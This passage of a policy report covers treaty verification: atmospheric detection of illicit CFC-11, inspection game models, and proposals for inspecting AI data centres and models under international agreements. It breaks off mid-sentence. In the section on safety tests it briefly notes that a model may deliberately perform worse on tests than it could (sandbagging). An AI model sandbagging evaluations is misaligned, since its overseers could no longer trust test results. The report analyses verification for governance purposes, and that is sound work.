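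One of the banned chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the protocol required all of them to stop by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They estimated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but leaks alone were unlikely to explain the increase, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. The pattern of measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

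Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues narrowed down the location a year later. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes carries air from the Chinese mainland. They combined the bursts of CFC-11 recorded there with weather models to estimate where the air had picked up the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

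Investigators on the ground also supplied evidence. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government disputed the scale of illegal production, but it inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and emissions fell quickly. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 found that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

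This is the best evidence that a serious treaty violation can be detected without a right of entry, but the method has limits. The new emissions began around 2013 and continued for about five years before anyone announced them. Researchers could not trace the rest of the global increase, partly because few stations monitor the air from large parts of the world. China was also willing to act. The offenders were private firms breaking Chinese law, and their product was a cheap foam ingredient that the government had little reason to protect.

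Air monitoring also eases the problem of who pays. One network of air samplers can cover every country that has signed the protocol, while an Antarctic inspection covers only a handful of stations. A few research agencies can afford to run the network, and everyone else benefits. But the treaty then depends on those agencies. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending funding for the NOAA laboratory that had detected the emissions.

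### Wetland missions by invitation

The Convention on Wetlands, signed in Ramsar, Iran, in 1971, relies on governments to invite expert visits. Members list important wetlands and promise to look after them. If a listed site is deteriorating, its government can ask for an advisory mission, in which a small team of experts visits, talks to officials and local people, and recommends remedies. Governments have invited dozens of these missions since the late 1980s.

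A government that wants help, or support against another ministry, has a good reason to ask for an expert mission. Nobody has to make an accusation, and the experts can go wherever the host takes them. But a government that is knowingly draining a marsh can choose not to ask. The Ramsar Convention also keeps a list of damaged wetlands, the Montreux Record, and normally adds a site only if its government agrees. The record holds about 50 of the convention's more than 2,500 sites, probably fewer than are actually damaged.

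Doñana, a large wetland in southern Spain, has been on the Montreux Record, the Ramsar Convention's list of threatened wetlands, since 1990. Missions visited in 2002 and 2011, while strawberry farms and a seaside resort continued to draw down its groundwater. The missions identified much of the problem but had no power to order wells closed. Stronger pressure came from outside the convention in June 2021, when the European Union's highest court ruled that Spain had broken EU law by failing to protect Doñana from excessive water extraction.

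### Expert review of climate reports

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments are asked to report on their greenhouse gas emissions and their progress towards their climate targets. The first reports under its common rules were due by the end of 2024, and fewer than half of the members submitted one on time, although the poorest countries and small island states had more freedom over timing. Expert teams review each report for missing data, check whether the government used accepted methods, and recommend improvements.

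Some reviews include a visit to the country, but the experts spend it questioning the officials who compiled the figures. They check that the figures follow the rules, but have no right to enter a power station or an oil field to verify them. The agreement requires the process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and the experts may not judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough. Members would probably not have accepted anything stricter, and reviews do help governments with inexperienced statistical offices.

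This weakness matters less for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from the coal, oil and gas it produces, imports and burns. Emissions from forests and farmland are harder to check. Methane leaks from oil and gas sites used to be hard to check too, but satellites can now detect large ones and often identify the facility. The UN Environment Programme began sending governments and companies alerts about these leaks in 2023. By late 2024 it had sent about 1,200 alerts and received a substantive response to about 1% of them. The response rate later improved, but most alerts still went unanswered.

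### Letting the public start a review

Another way to deal with governments' reluctance is to let someone else bring the case. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its member countries the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Governments rarely gain anything by complaining about how another government treats its own citizens, so the convention lets members of the public complain directly. They had brought 183 cases to the convention's compliance committee, according to *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (Revill, Katz and colleagues, 2021).

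The committee's nine experts do not represent their governments. The committee first rejects complaints that are anonymous or manifestly unreasonable, then sends its findings on the rest to a meeting of all the treaty's members, which normally endorses them by consensus. Revill and colleagues judge the system largely effective and credit its openness and the pressure on governments' reputations.

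The committee also has an advantage over most inspection systems because it can usually decide a case from papers and hearings. A resident who was refused a document by officials, for example, already has the letter of refusal. The public could do much less about a breach inside a guarded building. Revill and colleagues expect a similar complaints channel for weapons treaties to be highly contentious.

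### What outsiders can and cannot see

Substitutes for inspection work best when a breach leaves signs that outsiders can detect without the host's permission. The table shows what outsiders can see in five of these cases and what they could learn only by visiting a site.

| Suspected breach | What people can detect from outside | What still requires a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal CFC-11 production | Extra gas in the air, and roughly which region it came from | Which factory makes or uses it |
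| A large methane leak | The plume, and often the facility | The cause of the leak, and whether the operator has fixed it |
| Damage to a wetland | Shrinking water and new farmland | Who is taking the water, and whether they have a permit |
| Illegal fishing on the high seas | The ship's position, unless the crew hides it | The catch, the gear and the logbook |
| A breach at an Antarctic station | New buildings, runways and antennas | Fuel leaks, waste, permits and the purpose of equipment |

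Air measurements were a good substitute for inspectors in the CFC-11 case because no legitimate new source of the banned gas could have been large enough to explain what the researchers found. Satellite images of an Antarctic antenna are a poorer substitute because scientists and a navy can use the same dish. Remote monitoring of AI computing faces a similar difficulty if permitted and forbidden uses of the same chips look alike from outside.

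Detecting a breach does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Satellites have located individual methane leaks more precisely than air samplers located the source of CFC-11, yet most operators and governments did not reply to the alerts. China acted on CFC-11 because the evidence was public, the violation was clear and stopping it cost the government little. Where stopping a breach is expensive, cheaper monitoring will produce more findings but won't necessarily change how governments respond.

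## Whether an unused inspection right still deters

An inspection right that nobody uses could still be valuable, because the possibility of an inspection might stop a government from cheating. If so, the absence of challenge inspections since 1997 could be a sign of success. Mathematicians have studied such problems with game theory, the analysis of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces this work to arms control in the 1960s. The models show what would have to be true for an unused right to deter, though they can't show what any government was thinking.

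### A simple inspection game

Suppose State A has signed a treaty and State B has the right to inspect it. In each period, A decides whether to cheat and B decides whether to inspect, without knowing the other's choice. If A cheats, an inspection always detects it. If A complies, it neither gains nor loses. If it cheats, it gains b when B does not inspect and loses p when B does. Each inspection leaves B worse off by c, including the political harm from asking, and catching a violation spares B a loss of d.

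If the chance of an inspection is q, A can expect (1 − q)b − qp from cheating, so A gains by cheating only when q is below b/(b + p). If the chance of a violation is v, an inspection saves B an average of vd, which covers the cost c only when v is at least c/d.

Neither state can settle on a fixed choice. If B always inspected, A would comply and B would waste its money. If B then stopped, A would start cheating. The only stable outcome is for B to inspect and A to cheat unpredictably, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to prefer either of its options. A's gains and losses therefore determine how often B inspects, and B's costs and savings determine how often A cheats.

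| Situation | b | p | c | d | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation | Chance of a violation that B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Heavier penalty | 4 | 36 | 2 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Higher political cost of asking | 4 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Asking costs more than it saves | 4 | 12 | 25 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

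Tripling the penalty does not reduce cheating and only lets B inspect less often, so slightly more violations escape detection. Raising the political harm to B of asking for an inspection from 2 to 10 makes cheating five times as common, although A's gains and losses have not changed. Once asking harms B more than it helps, B tolerates violations rather than request an inspection. A knows this and always cheats, so the right has no effect.

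Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, look for a model in which penalties affect crime. In theirs, limited numbers of citizens and inspectors copy peers who are doing better, and chance eventually pushes everyone into the same behaviour. Heavy penalties usually eliminate crime, very light ones also work well, and moderate ones work worst. But penalties stop having an effect when inspectors are extremely rare relative to the people they watch. The model suits drivers and traffic police better than a handful of governments that decide deliberately whether to cheat.

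Real inspections can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) generalizes the game to account for how efficient an inspection is. Suppose an inspection finds only one violation in three, as when a host lets inspectors choose five of 15 rooms and the evidence is in one of them. With the starting numbers, B would then have to inspect 75% of the time instead of 25%, and A would cheat 30% of the time instead of 10%. If an inspection found less than a quarter of violations, A would gain by cheating even if B inspected every time.

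Deterrence also depends on how soon cheating is detected. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, start from the IAEA's aim of deterring states "by the risk of early detection". In one of their models, an inspected party gains more from cheating the longer it goes unnoticed, so it complies if it expects to be caught soon enough. They apply the model to a store of used reactor fuel in sealed casks, which inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year. If there are 100 casks and one seal is broken, a single extra visit that checks 84 seals gives an expected detection time of six months. Three extra visits that check 46 seals each give the same result. A few thorough inspections can therefore deter as well as more frequent superficial ones.

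### Committing to an inspection rate

If B can commit in advance to inspecting a little more than 25% of the time, A complies, because cheating would on average lose A more than it gained. B's average loss is then about 0.5 per period, all from inspections. Without the commitment, B's average loss from inspections and violations together is 2.

Commitment can make an inspection right useful even when B would otherwise never use it. In the last row of the table, an inspection costs 25 and saves only 20, so B never inspects and loses 20 every time A cheats. If B committed itself to inspecting just over a quarter of the time, A would comply and the inspections would cost B about 6.25 per period. The programme would be worthwhile even though no single inspection would be worth its cost.

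Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces this idea to Michael Maschler, who in 1966 extended Melvin Dresher's 1962 RAND Corporation model. In Dresher's game, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count how many are left. Maschler let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance and use something like a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, likewise conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party obeys the rules when it knows the inspection procedures beforehand.

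Such a promise is hard to keep because, if it works and A always complies, every inspection costs B money and finds nothing, so B is tempted to skip the next one. Von Stengel notes that the inspector needs some way to bind itself, and suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public random draw to decide when they take place. New START's annual quotas partly did this, but they did not oblige either side to inspect.

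A quota can still run out, and in von Stengel's version of Maschler's game, the inspected state complies while the inspector has visits left and cheats once they are gone. The Vienna Document had this weakness, since governments could use up Russia's inspection quota early in the year. In the model, the inspector does best by keeping the timing unpredictable until the end. If B has one inspection for 12 months, and A would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from a successful violation, B should pick the month at random, with a one-in-13 chance for each of the first 11 months and a two-in-13 chance for December.

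The game's cheating rates are not forecasts for real treaties. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, points out that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and treats this as a reason to study inspectors who credibly announce their strategy. But compliance would also be common if most parties never wanted to cheat.

### Whether the threat is enough

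In the simple game, B doesn't know whether A is cheating when B decides whether to inspect. A real government may get a warning first, such as a satellite image or a defector's report, so an unused right can deter. With the starting numbers, A would comply if a violation had at least a 25% chance of producing a warning and B always inspected after one. If innocent behaviour never produced a warning, B would never have to inspect, and the right could deter perfectly for decades without being used.

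This argument depends on B being willing to request an inspection. With c at 2 and d at 20, a request is worthwhile if the warning makes a violation more than 10% likely. If requesting an inspection becomes politically harder and c rises to 10, B needs to be more than 50% sure of a violation. If c exceeds 20, no warning can justify a request, and the inspection clause won't deter a potential violator who understands this.

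In practice, some warnings are false alarms, so governments that always acted on warnings would occasionally inspect an innocent state. A long period without any inspections therefore suggests either that warnings were very rare or that governments did not act on them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments made public accusations without requesting inspections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threat of inspection has made requests unnecessary.

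Potential violators can learn from this record. None of the accusations against Iran, the United States, Syria, Russia (over Alexei Navalny and again over Ukraine) and Sudan led to a request. A simple rule of probability, which begins by treating all odds as equally likely, puts the chance of a request in the next such dispute at one in eight, or 12.5%. That is half the 25% needed to deter A at the start, but slightly more than the 10% needed with the heavier penalty. A small chance of a request might therefore still deter violations if the penalty were severe enough. The cases differ too much for 12.5% to be a serious estimate, and the chance would be lower for a violation that nobody noticed.

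Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's former head, wrote in his foreword to Trapp and Tang that people who intend to use chemical weapons would show restraint if they were certain of being identified and punished. Otherwise, he wrote, a culture of impunity might emerge. His argument concerns prosecution for using the weapons, but it applies to inspections too, since inspectors can't expose a violation if nobody sends them.

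Deterrence doesn't require certain detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from complying, before the cost of monitoring. Secretly advancing brings 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does and restarts its own programme. A 32% chance of timely detection makes cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring that is just enough to deter a calculating government gives little protection against a reckless one.

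The threat to restart in Gan's model also has to be believable. A country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. If waiting had the higher payoff, detection would have no consequences and so would not deter cheating. Deterrence also becomes more expensive over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a cheat can catch up faster. In the example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay. The inputs are illustrative, and the monitoring operates throughout, so the model supports the claim that partial detection can deter, but not that an unused inspection right can.

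### What evidence would settle the dispute

The threat of an IAEA special inspection was not enough to deter several states from violations. Investigators later found that Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Syria had all carried out undeclared nuclear work while the agency had the right to request such an inspection. Syria was still doing so 14 years after the agency tried to use the right in North Korea.

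Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. He argues that weak monitoring deters less and can also tempt a state to cheat because it expects others to cheat. According to Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, information from other governments and public sources helped the IAEA uncover the cases in Iraq, Iran and Syria, while Romania, South Korea and Libya in effect reported themselves. A government planning a secret programme therefore had more reason to worry about foreign intelligence and its own insiders than about special inspections.

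These violations show that the right failed to deter some determined governments. It may have deterred others that considered a secret programme and gave it up without leaving a trace.

Clean-ups are harder to interpret. When Iran emptied the warehouse at Turquzabad, it may have been preparing for inspectors, in which case the possibility of a visit affected its behaviour. But hiding evidence is not compliance, and Iran also had reason to fear Israeli spies and bombs. A government that destroyed banned weapons because it feared an inspection would be stronger evidence of deterrence. Iraq secretly destroyed undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, according to American investigators who examined the programme after the 2003 invasion. But UN inspectors were already working in Iraq by then, so the case is better evidence that ongoing inspections deter than that an unused right does.

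Concessions made during consultations could also be evidence that the threat of inspection works. South Korea's and Libya's cooperation with the IAEA may be examples, although Libya's government also wanted sanctions lifted and had been negotiating secretly with the United States and Britain. The most useful evidence would be a dated record showing that a suspected state opened a site or corrected its declaration after someone privately mentioned an inspection. Consultations are usually confidential, so foreign ministries may hold such records without anyone else knowing.

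Comparing treaties could also help. If inspection rights strengthen quiet diplomacy, states should concede more in consultations under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no such right. The OPCW has quietly resolved a greater number of minor problems, but its large professional staff could also explain this, since the biological convention has a support unit of three people.

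### When a government already knows

Another state's satellites, spies and sensors may deter a government even if it doesn't expect an inspection. Baker notes that some American and Soviet arms treaties relied on national technical means without on-site inspections. Where such means work well, an inspection adds little. In the simple game, d is only what B gains from the inspection itself, so if B already knows most of what it needs, d might fall from 20 to 1. With c at 2, an inspection would then not be worth requesting even if B were sure that A was cheating.

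This may explain why an inspection right goes unused even when the treaty is working. It explains less about chemical and biological weapons. Revill, Borrie and colleagues point out that the facilities that make these weapons also have ordinary uses, so violations are hard to identify from a distance.

A state may also know about a violation and still fail to convince others. Other governments can accuse it of inventing or distorting secret evidence, especially if its intelligence agencies won't release that evidence. Revill, Borrie and colleagues cite the dispute over the INF Treaty, in which the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. They conclude that selective or missing public information contributed to the failure to resolve the dispute. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could demand one. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military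 officials what it said was the missile's launch canister, but the United States stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

An inspection by a neutral body can turn one government's private knowledge into a finding that others can use. A state with good satellites may therefore value an inspection mainly for helping it win support for sanctions, and a state that plans to act alone has less need of one.

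Governments can also be wrong about what they think they know. In the early 1980s the United States claimed that a yellow substance falling in South-East Asia was a chemical weapon, but academic researchers argued persuasively that it was honey-bee faeces. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had returned the previous November and found no stockpiles, and American teams found none after the invasion either. Inspections can therefore protect an innocent state as well as expose a guilty one, though they did not prevent the war in Iraq.

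### What non-use cannot show

Three groups of 100 states could have the same unused inspection right and the same public record, with no known violations and no inspections, for different reasons. In the first group, no government wants to cheat. In the second, 20 governments want to cheat but don't because they fear an inspection. In the third, 20 governments cheat and nobody notices. The record alone therefore can't show whether the right deterred cheating.

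States also comply for reasons unrelated to inspection. Revill, Borrie and colleagues list security benefits, reputation, domestic pressure and habit. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a commercial reason, because its members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. Most of its 193 members would probably not build chemical weapons even if the convention had no challenge inspections, so counting compliant states would greatly overstate how much the right to request them deters.

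Analysts also can't calculate the answer by putting real numbers into the inspection game. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that the gains and losses from cheating can often be estimated only very roughly, or not at all. They describe a dispute over the IAEA's attempts to replace political judgements about different states' incentives with a required probability of detection. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that officials were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

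Changes over time are a little more informative than a record that stays at zero. If violations became more common after a treaty lost its inspections, this would suggest the inspections had deterred them. Russia's possible small breach of New START's warhead limit in 2024 is weak evidence of such deterrence, because by then Russia had also suspended the treaty and was at war in Ukraine.

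## What inspectors would check under an AI agreement, and which rights exist now

No treaty yet gives one country the right to inspect another's AI data centres, but researchers have worked out what inspectors could look for there, and some have drafted full inspection clauses. A few governments and companies have begun to open AI models to outside examination under domestic law or voluntary promises.

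### What an agreement might restrict

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Governments could agree to limit the size of training runs, control who holds the chips, require safety tests before release or ban certain military uses.

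The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than people, has published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also require owners of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the banned level.

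In RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss less drastic rules, such as requiring developers to test, before releasing a new model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. They also warn that a state can obey a technical rule without achieving its purpose. Inspectors might correctly report that a training run stayed under the limit even though the resulting model was dangerous.

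Some AI agreements would be much easier to verify than others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal. They think rules on what data centres compute would become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They see only limited prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

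### What each check could show

| What inspectors examine | What they could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Chips that nobody declared |
| Data centres | Whether a site's size and equipment match its declaration | Small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Whether the declared work explains how the chips spent their time | Work behind false logs, or in small gaps in the record |
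| Model weights | Whether the model under test is the one in use | Another copy elsewhere |
| Safety tests | How a model performs on chosen tasks | Dangerous abilities that the tests do not bring out |
| Company records and staff | What managers approved and what worries employees | Projects that managers kept off the books |

Baker suggested in 2023 that every advanced AI chip carry a unique identifier. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from an operator's declaration and ask to see those chips. If an operator had declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If it had moved only ten, the chance would fall to about 26%. Inspectors could also examine the sampled chips for tampering. But they couldn't find undeclared chips this way, which is the weakness Hooper identified in nuclear safeguards.

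Large numbers of undeclared chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, so satellites may help to find them. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that a government could disguise a larger site by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or putting it in a power plant.

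Developers may also be able to spread one training run across several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. China's growing domestic chip industry could make tracking harder.

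Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what they are used for. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of every job. Verifiers re-run a sample of the jobs in a computing centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The operator then has to show that too little chip time is left over for a banned training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verifiers can account for 7 million of those hours. At the chip speed the MIRI draft assumes, the other 200,000 chip-hours would allow about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is below the draft's banned level, but two such months would exceed it.

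Power meters can show roughly how hard chips are working but are a poor guide to what the chips are working on. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run an existing model for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but would not have to see any code.

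A safety test is useful only if the developer submits the same model it uses. To show this, the developer can provide a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but a different model would produce a different string. Inspectors could then test the model inside secure hardware that hides the weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this if a well-resourced government tries to cheat.

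Even a secure test may not show whether a model is safe. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines AI verification as independently attesting to how developers trained a model, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. But the science of safety testing is still young, and a model may perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with missile inspections under the INF Treaty, where inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining whether an AI model will cause harm.

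Inspectors could also visit AI companies to review code, read training records and interview staff. A company might doctor its logs or move the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. Its employees may know about this, so several proposals rely on whistleblowers. The MIRI draft would have member states offer them asylum and would void contract terms that stop them from reporting. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well this would work, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

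Military systems need a different approach, because no army will let foreigners read all the software in a drone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that inspectors examine only the parts that AI must not control, such as those that decide on the use of force. They would also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software to detect later changes. An army could install new software soon after the inspectors left, so the fingerprint helps only if someone can check the system again.

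### How the studies combine monitoring with site visits

The early studies drew their methods from nuclear inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) still does, going through the agency's tools one by one. Baker concluded in 2023 that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors had already managed. His proposed system had at least five ways of detecting undeclared chips and three ways of detecting tampering at declared sites. He thought it would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections or less, partly because he found estimates of only 100 to 1,000 large data centres. Companies have built many more since then, so his cost comparison is out of date.

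Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods of verifying an AI agreement by the cooperation each requires. A government can use satellites, energy data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers without the suspected state's permission, but it needs permission to send inspectors to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Chips that report their own location or misuse would require manufacturers' cooperation, and companies already own many chips without these features. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that site visits could make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

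The Oxford report relies more on automatic checks. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that agreements might have to cover secret military uses of AI. It proposes that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Each country's own data centres would produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data they used. The neutral centre would then check the real code and data against these commitments and the agreed rules, without revealing the code or data to the other side. People from both sides would inspect all the hardware at the start, and monitoring would continue after that. Site visits would thus mainly serve to ensure that nobody had tampered with the automatic system.

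RAND's working paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. Only the three that depend on people could begin soon. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

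The MIRI draft would require continuous checks at every declared AI data centre, using inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-runs of computing jobs. If the treaty's technical body could not tell whether the chips were doing banned work, the operator would have to switch them off. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a host can benefit from leaving inspectors uncertain.

### Who could send inspectors

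The proposals focus much more on detecting violations than on deciding who may request an inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with trial audits that cover only the largest groups of chips and are designed to protect trade secrets. It envisions an international AI agency that would eventually carry out inspections. The table compares this with the other proposals.

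| Proposal | What would start an inspection |
|---|---|
| Baker | Short-notice visits to declared sites, often at random times; challenge inspections of suspicious places |
| Wasil and colleagues | Periodic visits or a permanent presence; short-notice inspections on suspicion, without saying whose |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Trial audits, then inspections by an international agency |
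| Harack and colleagues | Inspection of all relevant hardware; negotiators would choose whether people also step in when automatic checks are unclear |
| Baker and colleagues | Methods that could work under various trigger rules |
| Scher and colleagues | Continuous checks at declared sites; challenge inspections only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Unusual computing activity, a state's request or a routine visit |

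Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they replaced its council vote to stop an inspection with a rule that every council member must agree before one can start. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and the article on challenge inspections does not exclude a suspected member from the decision, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The suspected state would also have to approve the individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

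Once the council has agreed to an inspection, the draft is stricter than the chemical convention. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another country could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Scher and colleagues kept the council small because no agreement would work without the United States and China, and because fewer members can respond faster. The continuous checks at declared data centres would not need a vote. A veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a banned project.

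To avoid relying on accusations, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with information that operators volunteer. Unusual activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, which is hard to decide. A company that launches a popular product may suddenly use far more computing power, so sensitive triggers would send inspectors to many innocent sites. A patient violator could avoid setting off less sensitive triggers by increasing its activity slowly.

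### How AI differs from weapons

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a banned substance is present. The difference is smaller than this example suggests, because many chemical and biological plants also have civilian uses.

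Private companies own most of the chips and models. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas competing companies are driving AI. A government that signs an AI agreement would need domestic laws requiring these companies to admit inspectors. There are precedents for inspecting private companies, since the IAEA already inspects private nuclear plants and the OPCW inspects private chemical plants. But AI companies might object that an inspection could help a competitor.

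Their concern about secrets is reasonable. A spy who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, whereas building a missile from a stolen design takes a factory. Monitoring devices inside a data centre could also be used to steal the weights. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies of older treaties, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect governments to accept more transparency if they think the risks are greater. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. That would remove a large obstacle, but developers have yet to build or properly test many of these tools.

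Digital evidence can also disappear faster than physical evidence. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of the uranium particles that survived the clean-up at Turquzabad. An operator can delete a model in minutes or send a copy abroad before inspectors arrive. Even access within 24 hours would often come too late unless tamper-resistant logs or commitments already existed when the operator received notice. This is a strong argument for monitoring data centres before anyone suspects a violation.

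The rules would become outdated quickly. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed little since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. Better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a limit on operations that is safe one year may be too high a few years later. The MIRI draft would let members change its limits after the treaty takes effect. Frequent changes would make the rules more relevant but also give governments more to argue about.

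Finally, an AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap matters most when hiring people who can assess a training run or find a flaw in a safety test. Counting chips and checking seals require less specialised skills, so an inspectorate wouldn't have to match industry pay for everyone.

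### Rights that exist now

The rights that already exist let regulators or invited evaluators examine AI companies. None of them lets one country inspect another.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Law or promise | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate general-purpose models | Law | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Illinois law | Annual audits | Law | 2028 |
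| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Promise | Signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Promise | Pledged in September 2026 |
| US-China AI dialogue | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | Diplomatic commitment | Announced in September 2026 |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, to hand over documents and other information. The Commission must explain why it wants the information and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information isn't enough to judge whether the company has complied, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious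 risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists.

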